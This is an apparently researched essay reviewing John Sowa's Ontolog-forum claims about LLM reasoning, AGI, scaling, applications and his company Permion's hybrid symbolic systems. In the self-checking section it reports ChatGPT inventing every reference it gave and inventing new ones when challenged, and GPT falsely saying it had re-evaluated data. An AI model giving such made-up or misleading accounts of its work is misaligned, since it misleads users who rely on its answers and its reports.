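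The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. According to Aaronson's (2026) account of her lecture on the proof, in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, earlier attempts relied on two known codes and got stuck on the limitations of both. These codes are ways of writing out a solution so that errors show up in spot checks. The AI discovered a new code that gets around those limitations.

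A second proof followed in November. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables varies noticeably, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. Experts had built research programmes around proving this. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it using an internal Claude model and its own research software. The proof shows that such a polynomial of degree d has a variable with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

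According to Aaronson, an OpenAI model had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October, by finding an algorithm for a standard logic problem that is faster than the hypothesis allows. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many papers, so imitating the literature would have misled the model.

These results refute the claim that LLMs only retrieve, because there was no proof to retrieve. Sowa could object that the proofs recombine known pieces, but so do most proofs by people, and in his February 2024 slides he named new combinations as what LLMs are unreliable at. He could more plausibly argue that LLMs are still unreliable, since failures are announced much less often than successes. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried his own conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from the company's October release.

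The claim about altered problems is nearly as hard to defend. A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture is much further from anything in the training text than the Monty Hall problem with boxes. A current model may still fail on a reworded riddle, but that would no longer show that LLMs can't reason. The argument from the cerebellum included a definite prediction about the most complex mathematics, which turned out to be wrong.

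Sowa had anticipated systems of this kind. In a June 2025 thread listed on ontolog-forum, he discussed software that translates mathematics into formal proofs. He called such systems very useful and improving, but "very, very far from superintelligence".

### Whether they can judge their own answers

The third claim has held up better, though not in the form Sowa first gave it. He blamed GPT's design, but an LLM's output becomes part of its input as it writes. It can therefore write an answer, then a check of that answer, and continue based on the result.

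Shkotin gave a small example on 18 November 2024, in Hitzler's thread *Accelerating Knowledge Graph and Ontology Engineering with Large Language Models* (2024). He had given Google's Gemini a problem about natural numbers, the whole numbers used for counting. One number is 35 more than another. Subtracting a third number from the larger and adding it to the smaller makes them equal. What is the third number? Gemini called the numbers A, B and C and wrote:

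1. A = B + 35
2. A − C = B + C
3. Putting the first equation into the second gives B + 35 − C = B + C.
4. So 35 = 2C, and C = 17.5.

Gemini then noted that 17.5 is not a natural number and so fails a condition in the question. It correctly concluded that the problem has no solution and suggested that the question might contain a typo. The algebra is routine, but a system that merely followed the usual pattern for such problems might well have stopped at 17.5. Shkotin presented the example as evidence that generative AI can do more than abduction.

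Sowa answered the next day that arithmetic was a special case, and that exam problems are similar because almost every textbook uses the same methods. A computer may get 98% on such an exam, he wrote, but a 2% error in the design of an airplane can be fatal. This is true but doesn't address Shkotin's point, which was that Gemini had made a deduction. A system that makes valid deductions 98% of the time can reason, even if it is too unreliable to design an airplane alone.

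Other examples from the forum show how poor this self-checking could be. Peter Smith also asked ChatGPT where he could find a proof of a certain result, and it invented every reference it gave. When he complained about one, it apologized and invented a new set. (This is also evidence against pure retrieval, since a system that only retrieved would have returned real books and chapters.) Kingsley Idehen reported in July 2024 that asking "sure?" after every response leads to an endless loop.

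One example is Sowa's royal family experiment of April 2023, in which he asked GPT to list all siblings and then asked "Sure?" GPT apologized for the confusion, said it had re-evaluated the data, and gave the same list. Both lists left out Peter and Zara Phillips and the princesses Beatrice and Eugenie, two pairs of siblings GPT had named in the answer before the first list. The apology came from the pattern of the conversation, and there is no sign that GPT had checked anything.

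Sowa (2024) wrote in October that human evaluation of LLM output was far more reliable than the computational methods of the time. Newer models judge answers better than chance, but not well enough to go unchecked. In the protein experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, the LLM reviewer missed most of the wrong answers, and retrying after it flagged an answer did more harm than good. The questions were about database records, and a wrong database query can look reasonable. A model that works through a long proof presumably has to recognize and abandon many bad ideas, so it may judge its own work better in mathematics.

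Even there, people check a model's output before accepting it. When Aaronson announced the proof of his own conjecture, he did not yet understand it. He said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it. Sowa had been asking for this kind of outside test.

### AGI, scaling and Hinton

Sowa's record of predictions about neural networks is not good. In October 2022, in the thread *Causality and Machine Intelligence*, he recalled explaining in 2019 why Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, would make no breakthroughs with the technology they were using. ChatGPT, which is built on deep learning, came out eight weeks after that post.

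In April 2023, Sowa and the philosopher Barry Smith agreed that AGI would not be possible in the 21st century, and Sowa declined to predict anything about the 22nd. In the same thread, Abdoullaev expected it within three to six years. Patrick Logan asked for a definition of AGI that somebody could apply, and got none that satisfied him. Shkotin suggested a machine that acts like a normal person, first in some situations and eventually in any. Logan replied that there was no way to measure how far away "any situation" was. Smith thought a machine would also have to want things and have intentions.

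Sowa's tone hardened over the following months. In July 2023 he wrote that anyone who claimed GPT-like systems were approaching general intelligence was either misinformed or lying. In *The immense power of human intelligence*, Sowa (2024) called LLMs "pathetically weak compared to a rat brain" and repeated his bet against AGI this century. This comparison requires a single scale for ranking the two, and there isn't one. A rat can find its way around a cellar, which an LLM cannot do by itself, but rats cannot prove mathematical theorems.

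David Poole agreed with most of that post but thought it left out values. He wrote that a computer could not learn "thou shalt not kill" from observing how people behave, so somebody has to supply its preferences. His point is about what a system should aim at, and it would apply however capable the system is.

In the slides for his talk of 6 March 2024, Sowa raised the question of general intelligence under the title "A Path to AGI?" He answered with a joke by the comedian George Burns, which he said might be taken seriously, according to a message that Edwina (2024) quoted in a reply. By June he was blunter, writing that it was hopelessly misguided to hope that LLMs would "magically lead to AGI" or that spending billions of dollars on computing power would achieve it.

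In July 2024, Sowa argued that scaling could not work for models unable to tell true text from false. He described its supporters as believing that, with enough data, the probability of a correct answer would approach certainty. Without evaluation, he argued, more computation just produces more guesses, and random mixtures of data become less and less likely to be true or useful.

The argument depends on the words "without evaluation". Developers have since used a good deal of their extra computing power to train models on problems where a program can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. This adds evaluation to training, and the models have improved greatly. So Sowa may have been right that more text and hardware would not be enough, but he was wrong to conclude that large-scale computation was a waste. His bet on AGI has 74 years to run and still lacks an agreed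 definition, but it looks much worse than when he made it. Others on the forum still share his doubts that LLMs alone will lead to AGI. *Some notes on Ontologies and AI* (Berg-Cross, 2026) lists Sowa's 2024 talk among the critiques of LLMs as a direct path to AGI, and calls for rich cognitive models that keep track of a changing environment.

In July 2023 Sowa posted a note about a response to Hinton by LeCun and Bengio, and copied it into Shkotin's thread two days later. He agreed with LeCun that GPT is not as smart as a dog, and compared it to C-3PO, the talkative Star Wars robot who is useful for communication and follows the smarter R2-D2 around. He disagreed with building models of the world into LLMs. He wanted perception and action to control the system, with the LLM as their interpreter. Although Hinton is also known for his warnings about AI, the note discusses only ability and takes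 no position on whether AI endangers humanity.

The dangers Sowa did write about come from particular systems that make mistakes. In his March 2024 slides, he proposed a "central executive", a component that could revise or reject any output or action that may be wrong or dangerous. That May, in a post quoted by Jon Awbrey (2024), he compared it to the head of a corporation and said it would be held responsible for errors and disasters. It is unclear what this could mean for software, which can't be fined or fired, and the people who run it would still have to answer for what it does.

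## What language models are good for, and the hybrid systems Sowa proposed

On 2 October 2023 Sowa asked everybody on the forum who worked with LLMs to name one mission-critical application. He also wrote in Nadin's thread that companies were taking a huge amount of money from investors, and asked whether any of them had built something that was making money. Generative AI was at the top of the "hype cycle", Gartner's curve on which a new technology rises to inflated expectations and then drops into a "trough of disillusionment". Sowa expected the drop unless somebody could show applications that made money, and asked only when it would come.

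Whether a program is useful is a separate question from whether its failure could cause a disaster. A chatbot that answers questions about printers may save its maker a lot of money without being able to cause a disaster. A program that shuts down a reactor is mission-critical, though it may never earn any money. Most of the replies were about usefulness and did not discuss disasters.

Dan Brickley replied that this was "just getting silly". He had watched friends who work on the semantic web try an LLM, catch it inventing something or failing a logic puzzle, and dismiss it. He suggested that sceptics instead spend an hour a week cooperating with one. They could word the same request a hundred ways, as a dyslexic person or an immigrant might, and note which wordings it handled. They could collect failures in a separate hour. He wrote that much of the hype was preposterous, but that there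 was a historical milestone behind it. The exercise is useful, but it can't settle Sowa's question, because anyone deciding whether to trust a system with lives needs the list of failures.

Sowa answered that he was "extremely enthusiastic about LLMs and what they can and cannot do". He was looking for their limits, and saw a failure on one puzzle as a clue for research rather than an excuse to give up. He considered translation the only truly successful application so far, and he repeated the challenge.

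Kingsley Idehen suggested using LLMs for software support, where assistants inside a program could answer users' questions and fill a gap that had troubled software for years. He agreed that no car or airplane could depend on an LLM, but pointed out that many uses need less precision. A week later he posted a transcript in which ChatGPT, running inside his company's database software, contradicted its configuration for that session. Andrea Westerinen wanted people to use LLMs where they fit and other technologies where those are stronger, and did not expect LLMs to do brain surgery.

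Stefan Decker came closest to describing a mission-critical use. He was spending a million euros of his institute's reserves to prepare for what was coming. His example was doctors' reports on cancer patients, which exist only as free text because nobody has the resources to turn them into structured data. He hoped LLMs would do this "once we figure out the challenges". He added that ontologies would play a role, "But not for reasoning." Presumably they would supply the categories, such as the site and stage of a tumour, for the LLM to fill in. An ontology used this way can rule out a stage that doesn't exist, but it can't detect a stage II that should be a III. Some of these errors are tolerable in a study of 10,000 patients, where people can recheck a sample to estimate how common they are, but not when a doctor relies on the record to treat one patient.

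Alex Shkotin expected to find out in three to five years where LLMs would be used. Sowa replied that by then everybody else would have won the big contracts.

### Three safe uses

By 10 July 2024 Sowa had a list of his own, with three "safe and dependable" ways of using LLMs:

1. Translate between languages, including computer notations, for example to give a precise system an English front end.
2. Answer questions about a small body of closely related text, such as the manuals for some equipment or the complete works of one author.
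3. Generate guesses about a larger field, then test and correct them with the older methods of AI and computer science.

The third is his rule about testing. The first two contain no test, which is odd because he wrote the next day that anything LLMs generate is a guess. A small body of text makes a model less likely to mix up unrelated facts, but the model can still get the facts wrong. In Idehen's experiment, GPT had a small dataset about one family and still listed great-grandchildren as grandchildren.

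Lyle Anderson found it "very amusing" that members were discussing articles about ChatGPT instead of using it. He had used it extensively to translate German scientific papers, and a native speaker who knew the subject thought it had done really well. Sowa replied that many members used such systems extensively, and that the harshest articles came from developers and users. Anderson had a point, since the thread relied heavily on other people's articles. But translation, the use he described, was the first on Sowa's list.

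Sowa added that a good laptop with a couple of terabytes of storage could handle all three uses, and that the giant systems of Google and OpenAI were an irresponsible waste of hardware, electricity and water. An abstract that Shkotin posted a few days later partly supports him. It describes a dataset of *Nature Communications* articles from 72 disciplines. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it, small enough to run on a good laptop, performed about as well as GPT-4V on the dataset's own tests. But its developers had started from a model already trained on a huge amount of general text. An LLM trained from scratch only on the manuals for a tractor would not learn enough English to answer questions about them, so even an LLM small enough to run on a laptop must first be trained on far more hardware.

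### Letting the LLM translate and the logic compute

Sowa proposed using LLMs for the tasks he trusted them with and symbolic methods for everything else. His proposal took two forms, which he did not always distinguish.

In the simpler form, the LLM is only an interpreter. Suppose a customer asks what a debt of 1,000 euros will grow to in two years at 5% compound interest. The LLM turns the question into a formula:

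1000 × (1 + 0.05)²

An ordinary program computes 1,102.50, and the LLM puts the result into a sentence. In June 2024, Sowa cited as examples Idehen's system and Wolfram's, which uses LLMs to communicate in English but does all its computation by mathematical methods. The weak point is the LLM's translation from English into a formula. If it misses the word "compound" and writes 1000 × (1 + 2 × 0.05), the program will evaluate that formula correctly and return 1,100 instead of 1,102.50.

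In the more ambitious form, the LLM proposes an answer and a symbolic program tests it. Sowa and Arun Majumdar presented the version made by their company, Permion, in a talk on 8 November 2023. According to the abstract in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Fall Series Broader thoughts* (2023), Permion derives an ontology for each project or business from its policies, rules and specifications. It then reasons with conceptual graphs, and everything it produces is "guaranteed to be consistent with that ontology". In the chat, Majumdar claimed "Basically, zero-hallucinations" and offered to show how this compared with what others do.

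He also explained how Permion turns text into graphs. It first builds a "scaffolding" from word statistics, a method that works for any language. The method relies on Zipf's law, by which the r-th most common word in a text occurs about C/r times, where C depends on the text. At the h-point, a word's rank equals its number of occurrences, so r = C/r and r = √C. If C is 10,000, this is the 100th most common word. Words more common than this are mostly grammatical, like "the" and "of", while most of the less common ones carry the subject matter. Further computation then finds the modules of a graph. Statistics like these can show what a document is about, but they are a poor guide to what its rules require. When Dale Fitch asked whether the "logic" was an ontology, Majumdar answered that Permion induces the ontology and people also update it. The guarantee therefore depends on how good their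 corrections are.

A consistency check can also pass false statements, as it would have passed the lawyer's invented precedent. If an ontology has no facts about Alaska, "Anchorage is the capital of Alaska" is as consistent with it as "Juneau is the capital of Alaska". A system could avoid this by stating only what its ontology implies, but then it couldn't use any of the LLM's new guesses, and it would still repeat every mistake in the ontology. In full first-order logic, no program can confirm consistency in every case, for the same reason that a prover may never stop.

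Sowa's "central executive" would check actions as well as statements. He took the name from neuroscience in the message that Edwina quoted. Fixed rules seem better suited to checking actions than facts. Suppose an LLM that handles a company's invoices proposes to pay 50,000 euros, and the company requires two signatures for anything above 10,000. A simple program can stop the payment without knowing whether the invoice is genuine. It would still let through a 9,000-euro payment to a fraudster, but companies already have many written rules like this, so checking actions may be the most practical part of the proposal.

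### What VivoMind and Permion have shown

Sowa's claims for his own companies were much bolder than his claims for hybrid systems in general. In October 2023 he wrote that LLMs could not "even begin to meet" requirements that VivoMind's software had met in 2010. In June 2024 he claimed that a laptop with symbolic AI and a modest amount of LLM processing could "outperform the biggest and most expensive LLM systems on the planet", with guaranteed accuracy, but he did not specify the tasks. The claim is true of adding up a bank's accounts, which spreadsheets could already do in 1985, but nobody has shown that a laptop with symbolic AI could have found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

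In February 2025, forum member Michael DeBellis asked for an example of a purely symbolic system that came close to LLMs at handling language. He wanted one that could follow a conversation, change its tone or level of detail on request, use common sense and work out what a word like "it" refers to. He thought LLMs had solved common sense better than any earlier approach, and that it was unreasonable to expect reliable specialist knowledge from them as well. That knowledge could come from curated sources, which a program searches before the LLM answers.

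Sowa answered that VivoMind had done it between 2000 and 2010. He said VivoMind's system understood language far better than it generated it, and was more accurate and precise than every current LLM system without a symbolic component. He added that some US government agencies among VivoMind's clients would attest to this. He did not address tone, common sense or following a conversation. He also said that Permion had added LLMs to make its output more readable and elegant, which concedes part of DeBellis's point.

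Sowa had a commercial interest in these systems. Majumdar (2024), in *Decisions Predictions at the Speeds of Relevance at the Edge or Cloud*, advertised Permion's US government contracts and its partnership with the defence contractor Leidos. In *Permion technology and applications* (2025), Sowa shared a press release about the sale of two Permion products through Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. He was open about the connection, and confidentiality is a plausible reason for keeping clients' results private. But his evidence in these posts is slides and unnamed clients, with no public benchmark. By his own rule, the claims for Permion are guesses until somebody tests them. An obvious test would be to give Permion and a plain LLM the same public questions, as Allemang and Sequeda did with their system.

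Sowa (2026), in *AI Grand Challenge Awards*, announced that Permion had won one of the awards in a G7 competition for AI in government. By August he was saying that it had "beat all the big guys", which overstated the award. The contest lasted two weeks, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*. A panel picked seven of more than 100 proposals for up to 10,000 Canadian dollars each in further development. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026) gives no measurements of accuracy.

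### The 2026 demonstration

Sowa and Majumdar returned to the Ontology Summit on 3 June 2026 with a talk called "Reasoning Beats Pattern Matching". Their abstract, in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2026 Cognition* (2026), describes a cycle of four steps. Abduction proposes guesses, deduction derives what follows from them, evaluation chooses the best, and induction adds the result to what the system already knows. The abstract repeats the claim that LLMs cannot reason unless they find a suitable cycle on the web. That claim was already hard to defend, and the proofs that autumn made it harder. Sowa posted a second abstract in a thread that Baclawski had started, *John Sowa and Arun Majumdar at the Ontology Summit* (2026). It proposes "Large Graph Models" that would include LLMs as a special case. When Shkotin asked for the article about them, Sowa told him that it had not been written and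 had no schedule.

The fullest account of the demonstration is a review by James Lee Stakelum, who has no association with Permion but was promoting a framework of his own. Sowa (2026), in *Ontology Summit talk by Majumdar and Sowa*, reposted it and called it "quite accurate". Majumdar used a 2021 MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The program took in 100 web documents and ranked them to select the relevant ones. Twelve LLM agents, controlled by a logic engine, then wrote parts of a threat assessment at the same time. The report cited its sources, and an agent that could not answer did not guess. To run models too large for the memory, the software predicts which parts of a model are needed to answer a question and reads only those from the disk.

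Stakelum emphasized the absence of a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs LLMs, although the laptop's M1 Max processor has one built in. The system is still impressive engineering, and useful to anyone whose documents must stay on site. But it does not show that the laptop can outperform the largest LLMs, because Stakelum gives a speed (9,000 tokens per second) but no error rate, and a report that cites a source for every sentence can still misread those sources.

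The audience was also unsure what the conceptual graphs did. Nanjangud Narendra asked whether the system used them and, if so, how. Simon Polovina, who published an introduction to conceptual graphs in 2007, asked for a demonstration of them. Marcia Zeng posted a link to the recording of an earlier demonstration.

Stakelum had three criticisms of the design. First, a verified fact and a guess have the same form in Permion's logic, so the refusal to guess depends on someone setting a policy correctly. Second, he objected that the design splits an event into fragments, so that "Beethoven composed the Ninth Symphony in Vienna in 1824" becomes three separate facts that a program has to reassemble. This objection looks wrong for conceptual graphs, because their relations can link more than two things, as Polovina wrote in the same thread. Third, Stakelum thought that a separate vocabulary for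 every organization would not scale. Translating between every pair of n vocabularies requires n(n − 1)/2 translations, which is 45 for ten organizations and 4,950 for a hundred. Sowa's banking example suggests an answer, since a bank that uses the shared generic vocabulary needs only one translation, between that vocabulary and its own.

In August Sowa wrote that nobody should build new systems with OWL or "triple stores", which are databases that hold each fact as two things and a link between them. Idehen replied with live demonstrations by AI agents that he controls with this same technology. Majumdar wrote that people care only about solutions and results, not about how somebody made the tool. If he is right, a hybrid system does not need conceptual graphs in particular.

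A more serious problem is the source of the facts. Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, promised "guaranteed precision -- no hallucinations or approximations". In the same paragraph he said that Permion uses LLMs and web resources to supply the knowledge that Lenat had hoped to encode by hand. But in 2024 he had warned that the web is full of false data and that LLMs cannot filter it out. If Permion takes in false data, even perfect deduction from it can give a false answer.

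The post itself contains an example, an answer from Google's AI that Sowa pasted in after asking it to compare his work with Lenat's. The answer described Cyc as a "single, massive, unified knowledge base". Brickley asked what had become of Cyc's microtheories, which are separate contexts that may contradict one another. Doug Foxvog, a former ontologist at Cyc's developer, confirmed that they still existed and that Google's AI was wrong. Human experts caught the mistake, which Sowa had passed on despite knowing Cyc well.

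### Who checks an ontology that an LLM helped to write

The forum had argued about human checkers in November 2024, after Hitzler shared a position paper he had written with Cogan Shimizu. Hitzler and Shimizu proposed using LLMs to speed up work on ontologies and knowledge graphs, including building them, filling them with facts and matching them to one another. They wanted people to assemble ontologies from small reusable modules, such as one for a person's age or a change of ownership.

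Hitzler was most excited about complex matching, in which a single relation in one ontology corresponds to a whole pattern in another. For example, one ontology may link a person to a university with the relation worksFor, while another uses an Employment with an employee, an employer and a starting date. Hitzler wrote that LLMs had done such matching surprisingly well when the ontologies were modular. He was less confident about unusual subjects, and about deciding whether two entries refer to the same thing.

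Sowa objected that the paper paid little attention to evaluation and testing. He argued that people cannot check everything when large volumes of data arrive at high speed, so computers should remove at least 99% of the bad data and leave only the uncertain cases to people. Mike Bergman, an ontology developer, replied that the paper was about helping engineers and never proposed to remove them. He quoted its statement that LLMs save time "provided there is a (human) topic expert available" to check the facts. Sowa said he had seen this statement, but he called human checking "highly unreliable" because most people lack the skills and even experts make mistakes. A month earlier, he had called human evaluation far more reliable than the computational methods of the time.

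Chris Mungall, who works on biomedical ontologies, supplied evidence in December. Toro, Anagnostopoulos, Bello and colleagues (2024) had tested an LLM on ten such ontologies and asked curators to rate definitions written by the LLM and by people. The curators rated the LLM's definitions slightly lower on average, and the gap was wider among the more expert and confident curators. Mungall concluded that experienced people were better at noticing misleading output from the AI. Sowa was therefore right that many human checkers miss errors, but the results also support Hitzler and Shimizu, who had asked for an expert.

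Sowa's remedy of testing an LLM's output against an ontology does not work well here, because the output is the ontology. A program can look for contradictions in it, or compare it with an older ontology if there is one, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a new definition is right.

In *Apologies to anybody who has complained*, posted on 19 November, Sowa (2024) wrote that he loved LLM technology for what it can do, and that Permion used it extensively together with symbolic methods. He explained that he had posted his warnings because people were using LLMs without sufficient safeguards. He said he would now avoid repeating typical errors and post good examples of what can be done. Hitzler continued the work, and his *Some Advances in Neurosymbolic AI Related to Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) still lists LLM-based ontology engineering among his topics.

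### The challenge three years later

Shkotin's period of three to five years reached its three-year mark in October 2026. The question about money now has a fairly clear answer, because businesses and individuals pay for LLMs on a very large scale, and Idehen's example of software assistants has become ordinary. The drop that Sowa expected from a lack of paying applications did not happen. Investors may still lose a great deal, since the hardware is extremely expensive and costs may exceed revenue. In 2025 Sowa complained about the return on investment, which is easier to defend than the suggestion that there was nothing to sell.

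Mission-critical use is harder to judge, partly because Sowa never said whether an LLM paired with a checker would count. If it does, the machine-checked security proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries are a good candidate, since a memory error in widely used software can be a financial disaster. Permion would be another, because it sells products that contain LLMs and advertises "trusted AI for mission critical applications" in a press release. If Sowa meant an LLM that flies a plane with nothing to catch its mistakes, hardly anyone on the forum had claimed that LLMs could do this. Idehen and Westerinen had ruled out such uses within a week of his question.
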